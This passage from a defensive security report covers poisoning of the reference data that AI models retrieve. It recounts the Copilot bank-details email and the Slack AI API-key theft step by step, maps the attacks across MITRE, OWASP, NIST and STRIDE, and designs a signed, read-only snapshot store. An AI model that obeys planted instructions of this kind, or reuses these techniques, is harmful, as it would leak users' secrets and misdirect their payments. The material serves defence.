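5. They sent the email, and Copilot added it to its store (Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, T0093, and RAG Poisoning, T0070).
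6. When a user searched for the bank details, Copilot returned the attacker's account and cited the email in its usual format (Citations, T0067.000).

The email addresses both conditions for a successful attack. Opening with the question makes the passage likely to be retrieved. The instruction to disregard other sources counters competition from genuine documents, which often defeated a single PoisonedRAG text. The citation can also mislead careful users, because they will find a source if they check whether the answer has one.

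MITRE's account gives no success rate, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked. The account quotes Microsoft as saying it was investigating and continuously improving its protections.

### The Slack AI message

Twelve days later, the security company PromptArmor published an attack on Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack. The attacker steals a secret from a private channel by posting in a public one. In the demonstration, the secret was an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. MITRE records the attack as case CS0035.

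The attacker writes a message that begins with the name of the key, so that Slack AI will retrieve it when someone asks about the key (Retrieval Content Crafting). They post it in a public channel, and Slack AI adds it to its store (RAG Poisoning). Later, the victim asks Slack AI for the key, and the model receives the attacker's message along with the real key from the private channel (RAG Credential Harvesting, T0082). The message contains instructions for the model to display an error with a link to log in again, and to put the key in the link's web address (LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect). If the victim clicks the link, their browser sends the key to the attacker's server (LLM Response Rendering, T0077).

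The attacker never gains permission to read the private channel. The victim has permission to read both messages, and Slack AI puts both into the same model input. Limiting what each user can read would therefore not have stopped this attack, but keeping the public message out of the store would have.

Both products took in messages automatically, and both attacks used hidden instructions. The Copilot email also contained a false fact, but neither exercise tested a false fact on its own. These cases are therefore stronger evidence about injected instructions than about a quietly altered income limit. The journalist Thomas Germain's hot-dog-eating ranking is closer to an altered income limit, because it was simply a false claim.

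The cases also seem to have shaped the catalogue. MITRE added RAG Poisoning and three related techniques on 12 March 2025 and the Copilot case two days later. Its description of False RAG Entry Injection closely matches what Zenity did. Zenity also worked with MITRE on the agent techniques added in September 2025. The grade "Demonstrated" may rest on a small number of exercises, some by a company that helped write the catalogue, though this doesn't make the entries wrong.

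### Has a real attacker done this?

As of July 2026, MITRE had not graded any of the seven reference-data techniques "Realized". If it applies its grades consistently, this means it had accepted no case of a malicious attacker using any of them. Some of the newest entries are researchers' demonstrations. In case CS0066, researchers used a malicious email or document to make ChatGPT search a connected mailbox and leak what it found. In CS0067, researchers hid instructions in text on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and got an AI coding tool to reveal its own API key.

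Real attackers have used related techniques. MITRE grades AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) as Realized and cites a report of a malicious email tool that stole its users' messages. That attack changed the software the agent ran, not its reference data. MITRE also grades Training Data Poisoning as Realized. ATLAS's older incidents include the 2016 attack on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages until it produced abuse itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of launch. In another, someone submitted many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a shared service for checking suspicious files. Tay and VirusTotal both accepted data from almost anyone, as a synchronised mailbox does.

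MITRE's incident label can include intrusions by security researchers, as with the exposure of source code from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. MITRE classes the Slack and Copilot attacks as exercises, but they worked on products that people were using at the time.

The lack of a recorded malicious case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. ATLAS depends on people noticing an attack, identifying its cause and reporting it. A resident who receives a wrong income limit would probably blame the model or an outdated document, and the council might correct the answer without looking for an attacker. Theft through a poisoned message has a clearer victim but could be just as hard to trace. The record supports the claim that these attacks work on real products, but we can't use it to estimate how common they are.

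### Which mitigations MITRE links to these techniques

For each mitigation, MITRE lists the techniques it may counter and adds a short explanation. These are all the links to the nine techniques in the July 2026 edition:

| Technique | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Limit Public Release of Information |
| Retrieval Content Crafting | Generative AI Guardrails |
| RAG Poisoning | Generative AI Guardrails; AI Red Team |
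| False RAG Entry Injection | Generative AI Guardrails |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Memory Hardening; AI Red Team |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | AI Red Team |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Generative AI Guardrails |
| Training Data Poisoning | Limit Model Artifact Release; Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest; Sanitize Training Data; Validate AI Model; AI Bill of Materials; Maintain AI Dataset Provenance; AI Red Team |
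| Erode Dataset Integrity | Sanitize Training Data; Maintain AI Dataset Provenance |

ATLAS links RAG Poisoning to two mitigations, compared with seven for Training Data Poisoning. Generative AI Guardrails (M0020) check what goes into and comes out of a model. For retrieved documents, MITRE recommends looking for untrusted sources, malicious instructions, irrelevant material and sensitive data. These checks might have caught the Copilot email. They would probably miss an altered limit in the council's own rules, because the rules come from a trusted source, contain no instructions and answer the question. MITRE also suggests comparing the model's answer with an approved knowledge base, but if the attacker has poisoned that knowledge base, the comparison will confirm the false figure.

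The other link is to AI Red Team (M0035), which MITRE added on 21 July 2026. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. For RAG Poisoning, MITRE recommends planting controlled false or malicious content in the sources the application takes in, and using the results to improve source authorisation, provenance, content validation, indexing controls and filtering. A reviewed and versioned store provides several of these, but MITRE mentions them only as things to improve after a test.

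MITRE does not link RAG Poisoning to the mitigations that most resemble a read-only versioned store. Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (M0025) means keeping a record of a dataset's origin and every change to it. MITRE defines it for "datasets used for AI applications", which seems to include reference data, but links it mainly to techniques that corrupt training data or the models trained on it. Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005) restricts who can reach stored models and training data. Verify AI Artifacts (M0014) uses checksums, a kind of content hash, to detect files that an attacker has modified. All three could also be applied to a document store. MITRE does apply versioning to agent memory, since Memory Hardening (M0031) includes keeping known good versions.

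The missing links are more likely to be gaps in the catalogue than judgements that these controls would fail. MITRE publishes no effectiveness figures with its links, and provenance and access control are no less applicable to documents a model retrieves than to documents it trains on. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, is even less complete here. It connects attacks to defences through the files and other digital objects that both involve, but its entry for T0070, *RAG Poisoning*, has no such objects listed, only a request for readers to contribute some.

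## Where do OWASP, NIST and general security models place them?

OWASP, NIST and general security models older than LLMs also classify the attacks that MITRE labels, but they group them differently. The grouping matters because security teams often choose controls by looking up a label.

### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on securing software. Its lists have no legal force, but Respan (2026), which sells AI testing tools, notes that auditors and large customers treat them as a baseline. The Top 10 for LLM Applications is the OWASP list most relevant to reference data. OWASP (2026) released its third edition on 3 August 2026.

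Earlier editions of OWASP's LLM Top 10 ranked risks by a vote of practitioners. The 2026 edition gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and a record of real incidents the rest, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automatic classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them by type, according to ReversingLabs.

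These are the entries that bear on reference data:

| Entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Excessive Agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Data and Model Poisoning (Training Data Poisoning in 2023) | LLM03 | LLM04 | LLM05 |
| Misinformation (Overreliance in 2023) | LLM09 | LLM09 | LLM07 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | None | LLM08 | LLM09 |

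OWASP's numbers change between editions, so a number without a year is ambiguous. RAND's *Data Provenance*, for example, lists training data poisoning under its 2023 number, LLM03, which now belongs to Excessive Agency. Poisoning fell from fourth to fifth only because Excessive Agency moved above it, so the drop doesn't indicate that the risk has shrunk.

The vote and the incident record differed most on two entries. Prompt Injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database. Misinformation, which covers wrong but believable output, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* interprets this as showing that the most expensive failures involve no attacker.

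That may be true of most of them, but an incident record can't show it unless somebody traced the wrong answer to its cause. If the housing-grant assistant told residents the limit was 35,000, the report would probably describe a chatbot giving wrong information, whether or not an attacker had edited the rules. So the ranks are poor evidence of how common reference-data poisoning is. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* checked industry surveys and found no figure for how often any kind of data poisoning happens.

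### One attack under several OWASP entries

Data and Model Poisoning is the obvious OWASP entry for an altered income limit, although OWASP did not clearly cover such a case until its third edition. The 2023 title mentioned only training data, which matched how researchers used the term "poisoning" at the time. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, describes poisoning attacks as happening during training. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* added embedding data, but still explained the harm as what happens when someone tampers with a model's training data and its predictions get worse.

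The 2026 entry is broader, and Vectra AI quotes its definition as covering cases where "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts". Respan lists retrieval augmentation among the stages where this can happen, alongside pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding creation. The words "unsafe process" mean that accidents can count too, such as an index-building job that corrupts a figure.

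OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers the search components. It lists five risks, which are data poisoning, unauthorised access, leaks between groups of users who share an index, recovery of the original text from its embeddings, and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour, such as reduced empathy. According to Respan, the 2026 entry distinguishes these attacks from prompt injection because they exploit similarity search rather than the model's instruction-following. Many of them work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions.

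The two conditions for a successful planted passage help to separate these entries. An attacker who tunes a passage against the retriever's parameters, as in white-box PoisonedRAG, exploits similarity search to meet the retrieval condition, which fits the vector entry well. Someone who changes 30,000 to 35,000 in the council's own rules doesn't exploit similarity search, because the passage already ranked near the top.

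Ordinary security flaws can also expose an index. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* reports that the new vector entry cites authentication flaws in Milvus, a database for embeddings, and RAGFlow, a tool for building RAG applications. Both flaws have a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. An authentication flaw that gave a stranger write access to the index would let them change it without any editor or document reviewer seeing.

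Prompt Injection applies when a passage contains instructions. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) lists it separately from data poisoning among the main attacks on RAG. Vectra AI distinguishes the two by duration, saying that an injection's effect typically ends with the session, while poisoned data affects every user until someone cleans it. This works for a malicious message typed into a chat, but Respan points out that an injection written to a store affects every later session that reads it. The presence of instructions is therefore a better test than duration.

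OWASP's examples mix data poisoning with indirect prompt injection. Its 2025 vector entry illustrates data poisoning with a job applicant's résumé containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to recommend the candidate. This is indirect prompt injection delivered through a poisoned store. OWASP suggests using tools that detect hidden text and validating every document before it enters the store. Hidden-text detection would miss a false income limit written in visible text.

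The advice closest to a read-only store appears under Excessive Agency, although that category seems unrelated to poisoning. One fault Respan describes there is an integration that only needs to read data but connects with an account that can also update and delete it. The housing-grant assistant has this fault because its job is to answer questions, but it can also save corrections.

### Immutable logs and immutable data

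The 2025 vector entry recommends "immutable logs of retrieval activities". Such logs protect the record of what was retrieved, not the reference data itself.

A retrieval log records which passages the application fetched for each question. If nobody can alter the log, an attacker can't hide what the assistant retrieved. The log doesn't prevent an attacker from changing the income limit to 35,000, but it will show that the assistant retrieved the changed passage. It can later help the council find the residents who received the wrong figure, though it may not identify who changed the passage.

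OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning comes closer to protecting the data, recommending data version control to track changes in datasets and detect manipulation. Most of the surrounding advice concerns training, though the same practice would work for a folder of grant rules. Version control gives operators a history to inspect, but it doesn't stop the live application from reading a bad new version as soon as someone saves it.

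### OWASP's agentic list and the AI Exchange

In December 2025 OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, separate from its LLM list. It covers models that act, using tools and carrying memory from one session to the next, while the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application. Mend.io suggests asking whether a system can call tools, whether it keeps state between sessions and what it can write to.

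By these tests, the "save this correction" tool makes the housing-grant assistant at least partly an agent. Without the tool, it would be much closer to an ordinary component that retrieves passages and answers questions.

The relevant entry in OWASP's agentic top 10 is ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises it as poisoning RAG stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's reasoning or trigger harmful behaviour across sessions or agents. The context window is the text a model can take in at once. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI06 Explained* includes an attack that doesn't require changing a store, in which the attacker fills the context window until legitimate material no longer fits.

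ASI06 matches reference-data poisoning more closely than any single entry in the LLM list, because it names the stores and covers both false facts and instructions. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead describes the central problem as an agent that carries untrusted input forward. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* adds that the effect may appear days or weeks after the attacker writes the data. However, a team that thinks of its application as a simple question-answering tool might never consult the agentic list.

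The OWASP AI Exchange, another OWASP project, covers all kinds of AI. According to Snyk's *OWASP AI Exchange*, it counts "training and augmentation data" among the assets to protect, augmentation data being its term for reference data. The Exchange divides threats into those that arise during development, those that arrive through use, and other threats to the running system. OWASP's *2. Input threats* puts prompt injection in the group that arrives through use. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* includes the retrieval repository as an exception to the rule that such data is present only during development.

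### NIST's taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a taxonomy meant to give researchers and regulators shared terms. The 2025 edition covers predictive AI, such as image classifiers, separately from generative AI, such as LLMs. Vectra AI summarises the taxonomy's main categories as poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks. Evasion attacks use crafted inputs to fool a trained model, and privacy attacks extract information about the model or its data.

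For generative AI, NIST classes training-data poisoning as a supply chain attack, because developers often train on data and build on models from other parties. It classes attacks through retrieved material separately, as indirect prompt injection, which takes place after deployment. It lists knowledge-base poisoning there as one technique for making a system produce false or manipulated output, and gives PoisonedRAG as an example.

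NIST sorts attacks partly by what the attacker can control. In direct prompt injection the attacker controls the user's message, and in indirect prompt injection they control a resource that the model will read, such as a web page or document. The planted texts in PoisonedRAG make false claims and give the model no orders, but they reach the model through such a resource, as hidden commands do, so NIST classes both as indirect prompt injection.

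NIST's category is therefore wider than the usual meaning of indirect prompt injection. A supplier could truthfully tell a council that its product stops indirect prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions, and the council could wrongly assume that the product also catches false facts.

### STRIDE and the integrity of data

General security models classify the attack without any reference to AI. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 as a checklist for finding threats to software. Each letter stands for a threat to a property that a secure system should have:

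- Spoofing, or pretending to be someone else, threatens authenticity.
- Tampering threatens integrity, which means that data stays free of unauthorised changes.
- Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove who did it.
- Information disclosure threatens confidentiality.
- Denial of service threatens availability.
- Elevation of privilege means doing something without the necessary permission.

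A team using STRIDE draws a diagram of the system's data stores, programs and the flows between them, and considers which threats apply to each part. On the housing-grant diagram, every write path is an arrow leading to the passages or the index. Changing 30,000 to 35,000 is tampering with a data store. The attacker may also use another type of threat before making that change, such as spoofing an editor by logging in with a stolen password.

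STRIDE fits less well when the system permits the write. A resident who uses the correction tool doesn't break any access rule, because the council built the tool to accept corrections from anyone. The flaw is in the design, which turns an untrusted person's statement into trusted data.

An older model describes that fault more exactly. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba proposed giving each person or program $s$ and each piece of data $o$ an integrity level, $i(s)$ and $i(o)$. One version of the model has two rules. First, $s$ may write to $o$ only if

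$$i(s) \ge i(o).$$

Second, whenever $s$ reads $o$, the level of $s$ falls to

$$\min(i(s), i(o)).$$

Suppose the council's approved rules have level 2 and residents' messages have level 0. The assistant starts at level 2 but drops to 0 when it reads a resident's message, and from then on it may not write to the rules. It has to read residents' messages to answer their questions, so under Biba's model it could never safely have write access to the approved rules while serving the public. The same applies to the ingestion program, which drops to level 0 once it reads a stranger's email and may not then add that email to a level 2 index.

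These rules depend on who wrote something and what the writer had read, so they can't detect false content. An editor with level 2 access can still type the wrong figure, 35,000, by mistake or on purpose.

### Two attacks classified under each scheme

The table classifies the altered income limit and the planted instruction for the assistant to ask applicants to email their bank details. Some placements are matters of judgement, particularly where OWASP's entries overlap.

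| Scheme | Sorts mainly by | Limit changed to 35,000 | Line asking for bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's aim at each stage | RAG Poisoning | RAG Poisoning, then indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP LLM list, 2025 | A mixture of cause, component and effect | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning; LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM01 Prompt Injection; LLM08 |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | The same mixture | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM01 Prompt Injection; LLM05 |
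| OWASP agentic list, 2025 | What goes wrong in an agent | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | ASI06; possibly ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Stage of the life cycle | Manipulation of augmentation data | Prompt injection, an input threat |
| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 | Stage of the life cycle and what the attacker controls | Knowledge-base poisoning, under indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
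| STRIDE | The security property at risk | Tampering | Tampering, then information disclosure |

By its effect, the altered limit would also count as Misinformation in both editions of the LLM list.

### Why the schemes disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from sorting threats by life-cycle stage, because reference data can belong to more than one stage. Vectra AI counts the retrieval index as a runtime surface, while the AI Exchange discusses the retrieval repository alongside development-time threats. Each placement is reasonable for a different kind of system. The housing-grant mailbox feeds the index while residents are using the assistant, but a set of rules that staff publish once a year changes only before the assistant reads it. An operator who stops runtime writes moves most of the exposure to the preparation stage, which changes the correct label.

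Sorting by component has a different weakness. The vector entry applies to systems that use similarity search. If the council kept its income limits in a lookup table, an attacker could make the same edit and cause the same wrong answers, but the entry would not apply because no embeddings would be involved.

Labels based on effect are the most stable, since a false limit is a loss of integrity wherever the council stores it, but they are little help in finding the cause. "Tampering" covers both a stolen editor's login and a rogue index-building job, and "Misinformation" covers typing errors as well as attacks.

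Invicti reports that an appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps each risk to nine other frameworks. For poisoning, Vectra AI found that the appendix links to ATLAS tactics but not to individual techniques. A reader who starts from LLM05 would therefore learn what an attacker might be trying to achieve, but would have to find the RAG Poisoning technique on their own.

### How a label can lead to the wrong control

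Suppose a council officer learns that the assistant is quoting 35,000, suspects an attack and files it under Data and Model Poisoning. Many of the ten measures recommended in OWASP's 2025 entry concern training, such as monitoring training loss (a measure of a model's errors as it learns). The council didn't train the model, so it could ask the supplier to investigate. The supplier would find nothing wrong because the weights are fine, and the assistant would go on retrieving the altered passage.

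HackerDNA's description of the 2026 entry could mislead in the same way. HackerDNA says that nobody can patch this kind of problem, and that the remedy is to revalidate the data or to retrain or replace the model. If the poison is in the store, retraining or replacing the model would leave the false figure in place.

Two of OWASP's 2025 measures could increase exposure to poisoned reference data. The first stores information from users in a vector database, so that developers can adjust it without retraining the model. The second adds RAG to reduce invented answers. Both are sensible for their stated purposes, but they give the application more reference data, and the first puts users' text into a store that the application may later treat as authoritative. A team that adopted them to protect against poisoning would also need to control who can write to that store.

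Other labels can mislead a team that is dealing with a false fact:

- **Prompt Injection** leads to filters for suspicious instructions, which the altered limit doesn't contain. HackerDNA says that the 2026 list also recommends a check from the programmer Simon Willison, which looks for agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate externally. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the most damaging attacks. But the altered limit needs no private data or external communication. Nor does the bank-details line, because the applicants send the email themselves.
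- **Vector and Embedding Weaknesses** leads to permission-aware search, which keeps users from retrieving documents they aren't allowed to see. Residents are supposed to see the income limit, so the search would deliver the false one to them correctly.
- **Misinformation** may lead a team to tie answers more closely to the retrieved documents. This helps when a model invents facts, but here it would make the assistant repeat the altered document more faithfully.

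The labels are still useful for reporting incidents and answering auditors, but when choosing controls it is safer to start with the data that produced the answer. Vectra AI reduces the problem to who can write to the data and who watches the writes, and those questions apply equally to a false limit and a hidden instruction. Some controls also work under more than one label. RAND lists data provenance against both prompt injection and training data poisoning, because a record of where text came from is useful whatever the text contains.

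## How is a versioned, reviewed, read-only store built?

The housing-grant assistant has six write paths because it answers from a store that people and programs keep changing. The alternative is to prepare the data elsewhere, have a second person check each change, and give the assistant a finished copy that it can read but not change. Such a store must be versioned, reviewed and read-only, and a store can have any of these properties without the others.

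A store is versioned if it keeps every state it has been in. When the council changes the income limit, the store keeps the old text and records when the change was made and which account made it. The council can then compare the versions and restore the old one, but versioning alone doesn't stop a bad edit from going live at once.

A store is reviewed if a second person approves each change before the application can use it, so one editor's stolen login is not enough to change an answer. Review does not stop someone who can bypass it by writing directly to the index.

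A store is read-only at runtime if the serving process, the program that answers residents, has no permission to write to it. A resident therefore can't get the assistant to save a false correction there. The assistant will still repeat any errors in what the council has published.

Existing tools often provide only some of these properties. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores that keep a version of every change and that a developer can attach as read-only, but the developer has to build any review step. *vouch*, an early-stage open-source knowledge base for AI agents, has versions and an approval step, in which agents propose claims and a human or a trusted agent accepts them. However, its commands for archiving a claim or marking it as superseded take effect without approval, so an agent with access to those commands could archive the correct income limit.

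### From a proposed change to a live answer

Suppose the council really raises the limit from 30,000 to 32,000. The assistant currently answers from snapshot 41. A snapshot is a complete, numbered version of the reference data that nobody changes after publication, so the new limit has to go into snapshot 42.

| Step | What happens | Who holds which credential |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed change | An editor changes the figure in a copy of the grant rules | Editors can propose changes but can't add them to the approved text |
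| 2. Visible difference | The repository displays the old and new lines together | Reviewers need only read access |
| 3. Approval | A second officer accepts the change | Approvers can accept other people's changes but not their own |
| 4. Clean build | A program makes new passages, embeddings and an index | The build job can read the approved text and write to an empty folder |
| 5. Hashing | The build job computes a fingerprint of every file | No further permission |
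| 6. Signing | A separate service signs the list of fingerprints | Only this service holds the private signing key |
| 7. Publication | A publishing job copies the files into storage as snapshot 42 | The job can add snapshots but can't overwrite or delete them |
| 8. Read-only mounting | The hosting platform attaches snapshot 42 to the assistant's machine | Platform administrators control the attachment; the assistant's account can only read |
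| 9. Verification at start-up | A new copy of the assistant checks the signature and fingerprints before it answers anyone | The assistant holds the public key, which can check signatures but not make them |
| 10. Switch | The release manager changes the release pointer from 41 to 42 | Only the release manager can write to the pointer |

The release pointer is the setting that determines which snapshot the running application uses. Residents keep getting answers from snapshot 41 until the last step, so a failure in an earlier step delays the new limit but doesn't break the service.

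The comparison between the old and new versions is useful only if it shows the officer the words that the model will later receive. In a text file the officer sees the changed line, but for a PDF or a spreadsheet many tools report only that the file has changed. The council should therefore convert such files to plain text before approval, which also exposes white text on a white background. The officer may still miss a false figure in the converted text.

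An approval has to apply to an exact text, so the repository should cancel it whenever the proposal changes. Otherwise, the editor could change the proposal after the officer accepts it, and text the officer never approved would go live.

New documents need approval as much as edits do. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes signed update packages for devices that run an LLM offline. In this design, one key is enough to add passages, but replacing or deleting existing ones requires signatures from several editors. The rule for additions is too lenient for a store like the council's, since attacks such as CorruptRAG need only one added passage.

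A clean build starts with an empty folder, the approved text and a fixed version of the software. It is slower than updating the previous index, but an update carries forward any tampering with that index. If someone altered a passage directly in the index of snapshot 41, a clean build of snapshot 42 will not contain the change. Biba's rules permit the build job to write a level 2 index because the job reads only level 2 text.

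Signing is separate from building because the build job runs a lot of third-party code, such as file converters and the embedding model, any of which might be compromised. The signing service should run almost no third-party code, and it should sign only builds that started from an approved revision.

Dividing the credentials works only if different people hold them. An administrator who controls the repository's settings, the signing service and the release pointer can carry out all ten steps alone.

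### Hashes, hash trees and the manifest

The fingerprint in step 5 is a content hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any length. Changing any part of the file, such as replacing 32,000 with 35,000, produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same hash.

An attacker who can replace both a file and its recorded hash will pass the check, because a hash alone doesn't show who computed it. The council therefore uses a manifest, which is a signed list of every file in a snapshot and its content hash. One signature protects all the files, because changing a file means its hash no longer matches the list, and changing the list invalidates the signature.

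Checking the manifest is fast. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis build on an earlier study, *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026), which tested a package of 950 passages on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. Verifying the signature and hashes took a median of 4.4 milliseconds, while computing the embeddings took 28.8 minutes.

A plain list suits the start-up check, when the application has to read every file anyway. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, suits a program that wants to check one passage without holding the whole list. With four passages $P_1$ to $P_4$, the build job computes $h_i = H(P_i)$ for each, where $H$ is the hash function. It then hashes them in pairs, and hashes the two results together to get the root:

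$$R = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining two values end to end. The signing service signs $R$. To check $P_3$, a program computes $h_3$ from the text in front of it and needs two more values, $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \| h_2)$. These are sibling hashes, the neighbours of each value on the path up to the root. If the result equals the signed $R$, the passage belongs to the snapshot.

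Each level of the tree halves the number of values. The council's 2,048 passages become 1,024 values, then 512, and reach a single root after 11 levels, because $2^{11} = 2048$. Verifying one passage therefore takes 11 sibling hashes, or 352 bytes, compared with 65,536 bytes for the full list. For the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues used, the proof would need 25 sibling hashes, or 800 bytes, compared with 672 million bytes for the list.

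The input to each hash should include more than the text. *MerkleSpeech* (2026), a system for proving where speech recordings come from, also includes the recording's identifier, the position of the chunk and the processing settings. A genuine chunk from one recording then fails the check if somebody presents it as part of another. For the housing store, this would mean hashing each passage together with its document, position, snapshot number and embedding.

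Start-up verification misses later changes, which the application can detect by checking each passage before adding it to the model's input. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), a study of hiding stolen data in embeddings, recommends a similar approach using signatures. The embedding service signs each embedding with a key that no other program can use, the retrieval service checks the signature at query time, and a scheduled job rechecks the whole store nightly or hourly. The scheduled job catches direct writes to storage and old data restored from a backup.

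These checks establish only that a passage is authentic. Whether it was the right passage to retrieve depends on the embeddings and the search program.

### Signed embeddings can still be wrong

A signature shows who published a file, but not that an embedding matches its text. Suppose an attacker controls the program that supplies the embeddings. They leave the text of a passage about office hours unchanged but give the passage an embedding close to those of questions about income limits. The reviewers see nothing wrong, and the signature is valid, but the assistant retrieves the office-hours passage when residents ask about income limits.

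One possible check is to compute the embedding again and compare. The trouble is that two machines rarely produce exactly the same numbers, because they may add them in a different order and round differently. A checker therefore has to allow some difference, which the attacker can use. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out how much this gives away. Let $\theta_g$ be the angle between the question's embedding and that of the correct passage, and $\theta_c$ the angle to the closest wrong passage. If the checker accepts any embedding within an angle $\alpha$ of the recomputed one, the attacker can move a wrong passage into first place whenever

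$$\theta_c - \theta_g < \alpha.$$

These margins are small. On a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the median margin was 5.2° for one embedding model and 7.4° for another. A tolerance of 2.6° left 25% of questions exposed with the first model and 17% with the second, counting only questions for which the correct passage normally came first. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance at about 25°, wide enough for a less precise form of arithmetic that needs less computation, at least 98% were exposed.

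Exposure does not always lead to a wrong answer. In a test of 100 questions on a small local model, the researchers planted a note claiming that the requested information was unavailable, and gave it a misleading embedding. Correct answers fell from 75% to 39% with the 25° tolerance, but only to 74% with 2.6°, because the off-topic note's embedding could seldom move far enough for the note to be retrieved.

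The clean build avoids most of this problem by computing every embedding itself from approved text. A second machine can repeat the build to guard against a compromised build job. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis suggest comparing rounded values instead of exact ones. Many vector databases already store embeddings in a coarse form, which usually removes small differences. When a number is very close to the boundary between two rounded values, the checker accepts either, then replaces the supplied value with its own. This method accepted every honestly computed embedding in their samples on three hardware platforms, and it left the publisher no freedom to steer the search.

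### Who can still override each kind of immutability

"Immutable" and "read-only" always mean that some particular people can't make a change. The four common mechanisms differ in who those people are.

| Mechanism | What it prevents | Who can still override it |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions or a read-only mount | Writes by the serving process | The machine's administrator |
| A read-only database role | Writes through that login | The database's owner, or anyone with a more powerful login |
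| Write-once object storage | Overwriting or deleting a stored file before a set date | Depending on the setting, specially authorised staff or nobody |
| An append-only log | Changing past entries unnoticed | The log's operator, though copies held elsewhere would expose the change |

Anthropic's memory stores illustrate the first mechanism. When a developer attaches a store as read-only, the file system rejects any write the model attempts. But access is read-write by default, and the restriction applies only to that session. Another session with write access can still change the store, and the change reaches every session that shares it, so read-only access does not provide a fixed snapshot. Anthropic describes the store's versions as immutable, but it may delete older ones after 30 days. The owner can also blank out a past version's content while keeping the record that it existed, or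 delete the store with all its versions.

Database roles often fail to protect a store because nobody sets them up. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested a production knowledge graph with 42 million entries, where AI agents shared one database session with read and write access. Read-only access removed the direct route for altering the graph.

Write-once storage can restrict administrators too. Amazon's version, Object Lock, has a governance mode, which staff with a special permission can bypass, and a compliance mode, in which even the account's owner can't delete a file before its retention date. Neither mode stops someone from uploading a newer version under the same name, so the application may load that version unless it requests an exact version or checks the file's hash.

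In the stronger kind of append-only log, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. Git, the version control system, links its revisions in this way. An administrator can rewrite a Git repository's history, but this changes the identifiers of the later revisions, and anyone who kept one of the original identifiers can prove that the history was rewritten. Someone other than the administrator must therefore keep a copy of those identifiers.

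### What the NSA and its partners recommend

*AI Data Security* is the most authoritative government guidance on signatures and append-only records for AI data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued it in May 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies recommend signing the original version of a dataset and having each later revision "signed by the person who made the change". This goes further than the council's pipeline, where a single service signs the finished manifest. A personal signature on the edit from 30,000 to 32,000 would show whose key signed it, even if an administrator later altered the repository's account records. The agencies also recommend signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break.

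To track the history of the data, the agencies recommend a signed database with an "immutable, append-only ledger of data changes", so that no single party can alter the data undetected. Each update should be added as a new entry, with the change documented, and hashes should confirm that nothing has changed in storage or transit. The agencies recommend append-only storage "where feasible", because an organisation may need to delete material that is no longer relevant. A council that stores residents' emails would soon need to delete some, which is one reason to keep personal data out of permanent snapshots.

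The guidance on signatures covers training and other processes that change a model's parameters, and the instruction to stop if the database fails its certificate check applies to training runs. The advice on ledgers also covers data for operating AI systems. It seems reasonable to apply the first two to reference data as well, since a signature works the same way whether a program trains on the file or retrieves from it.

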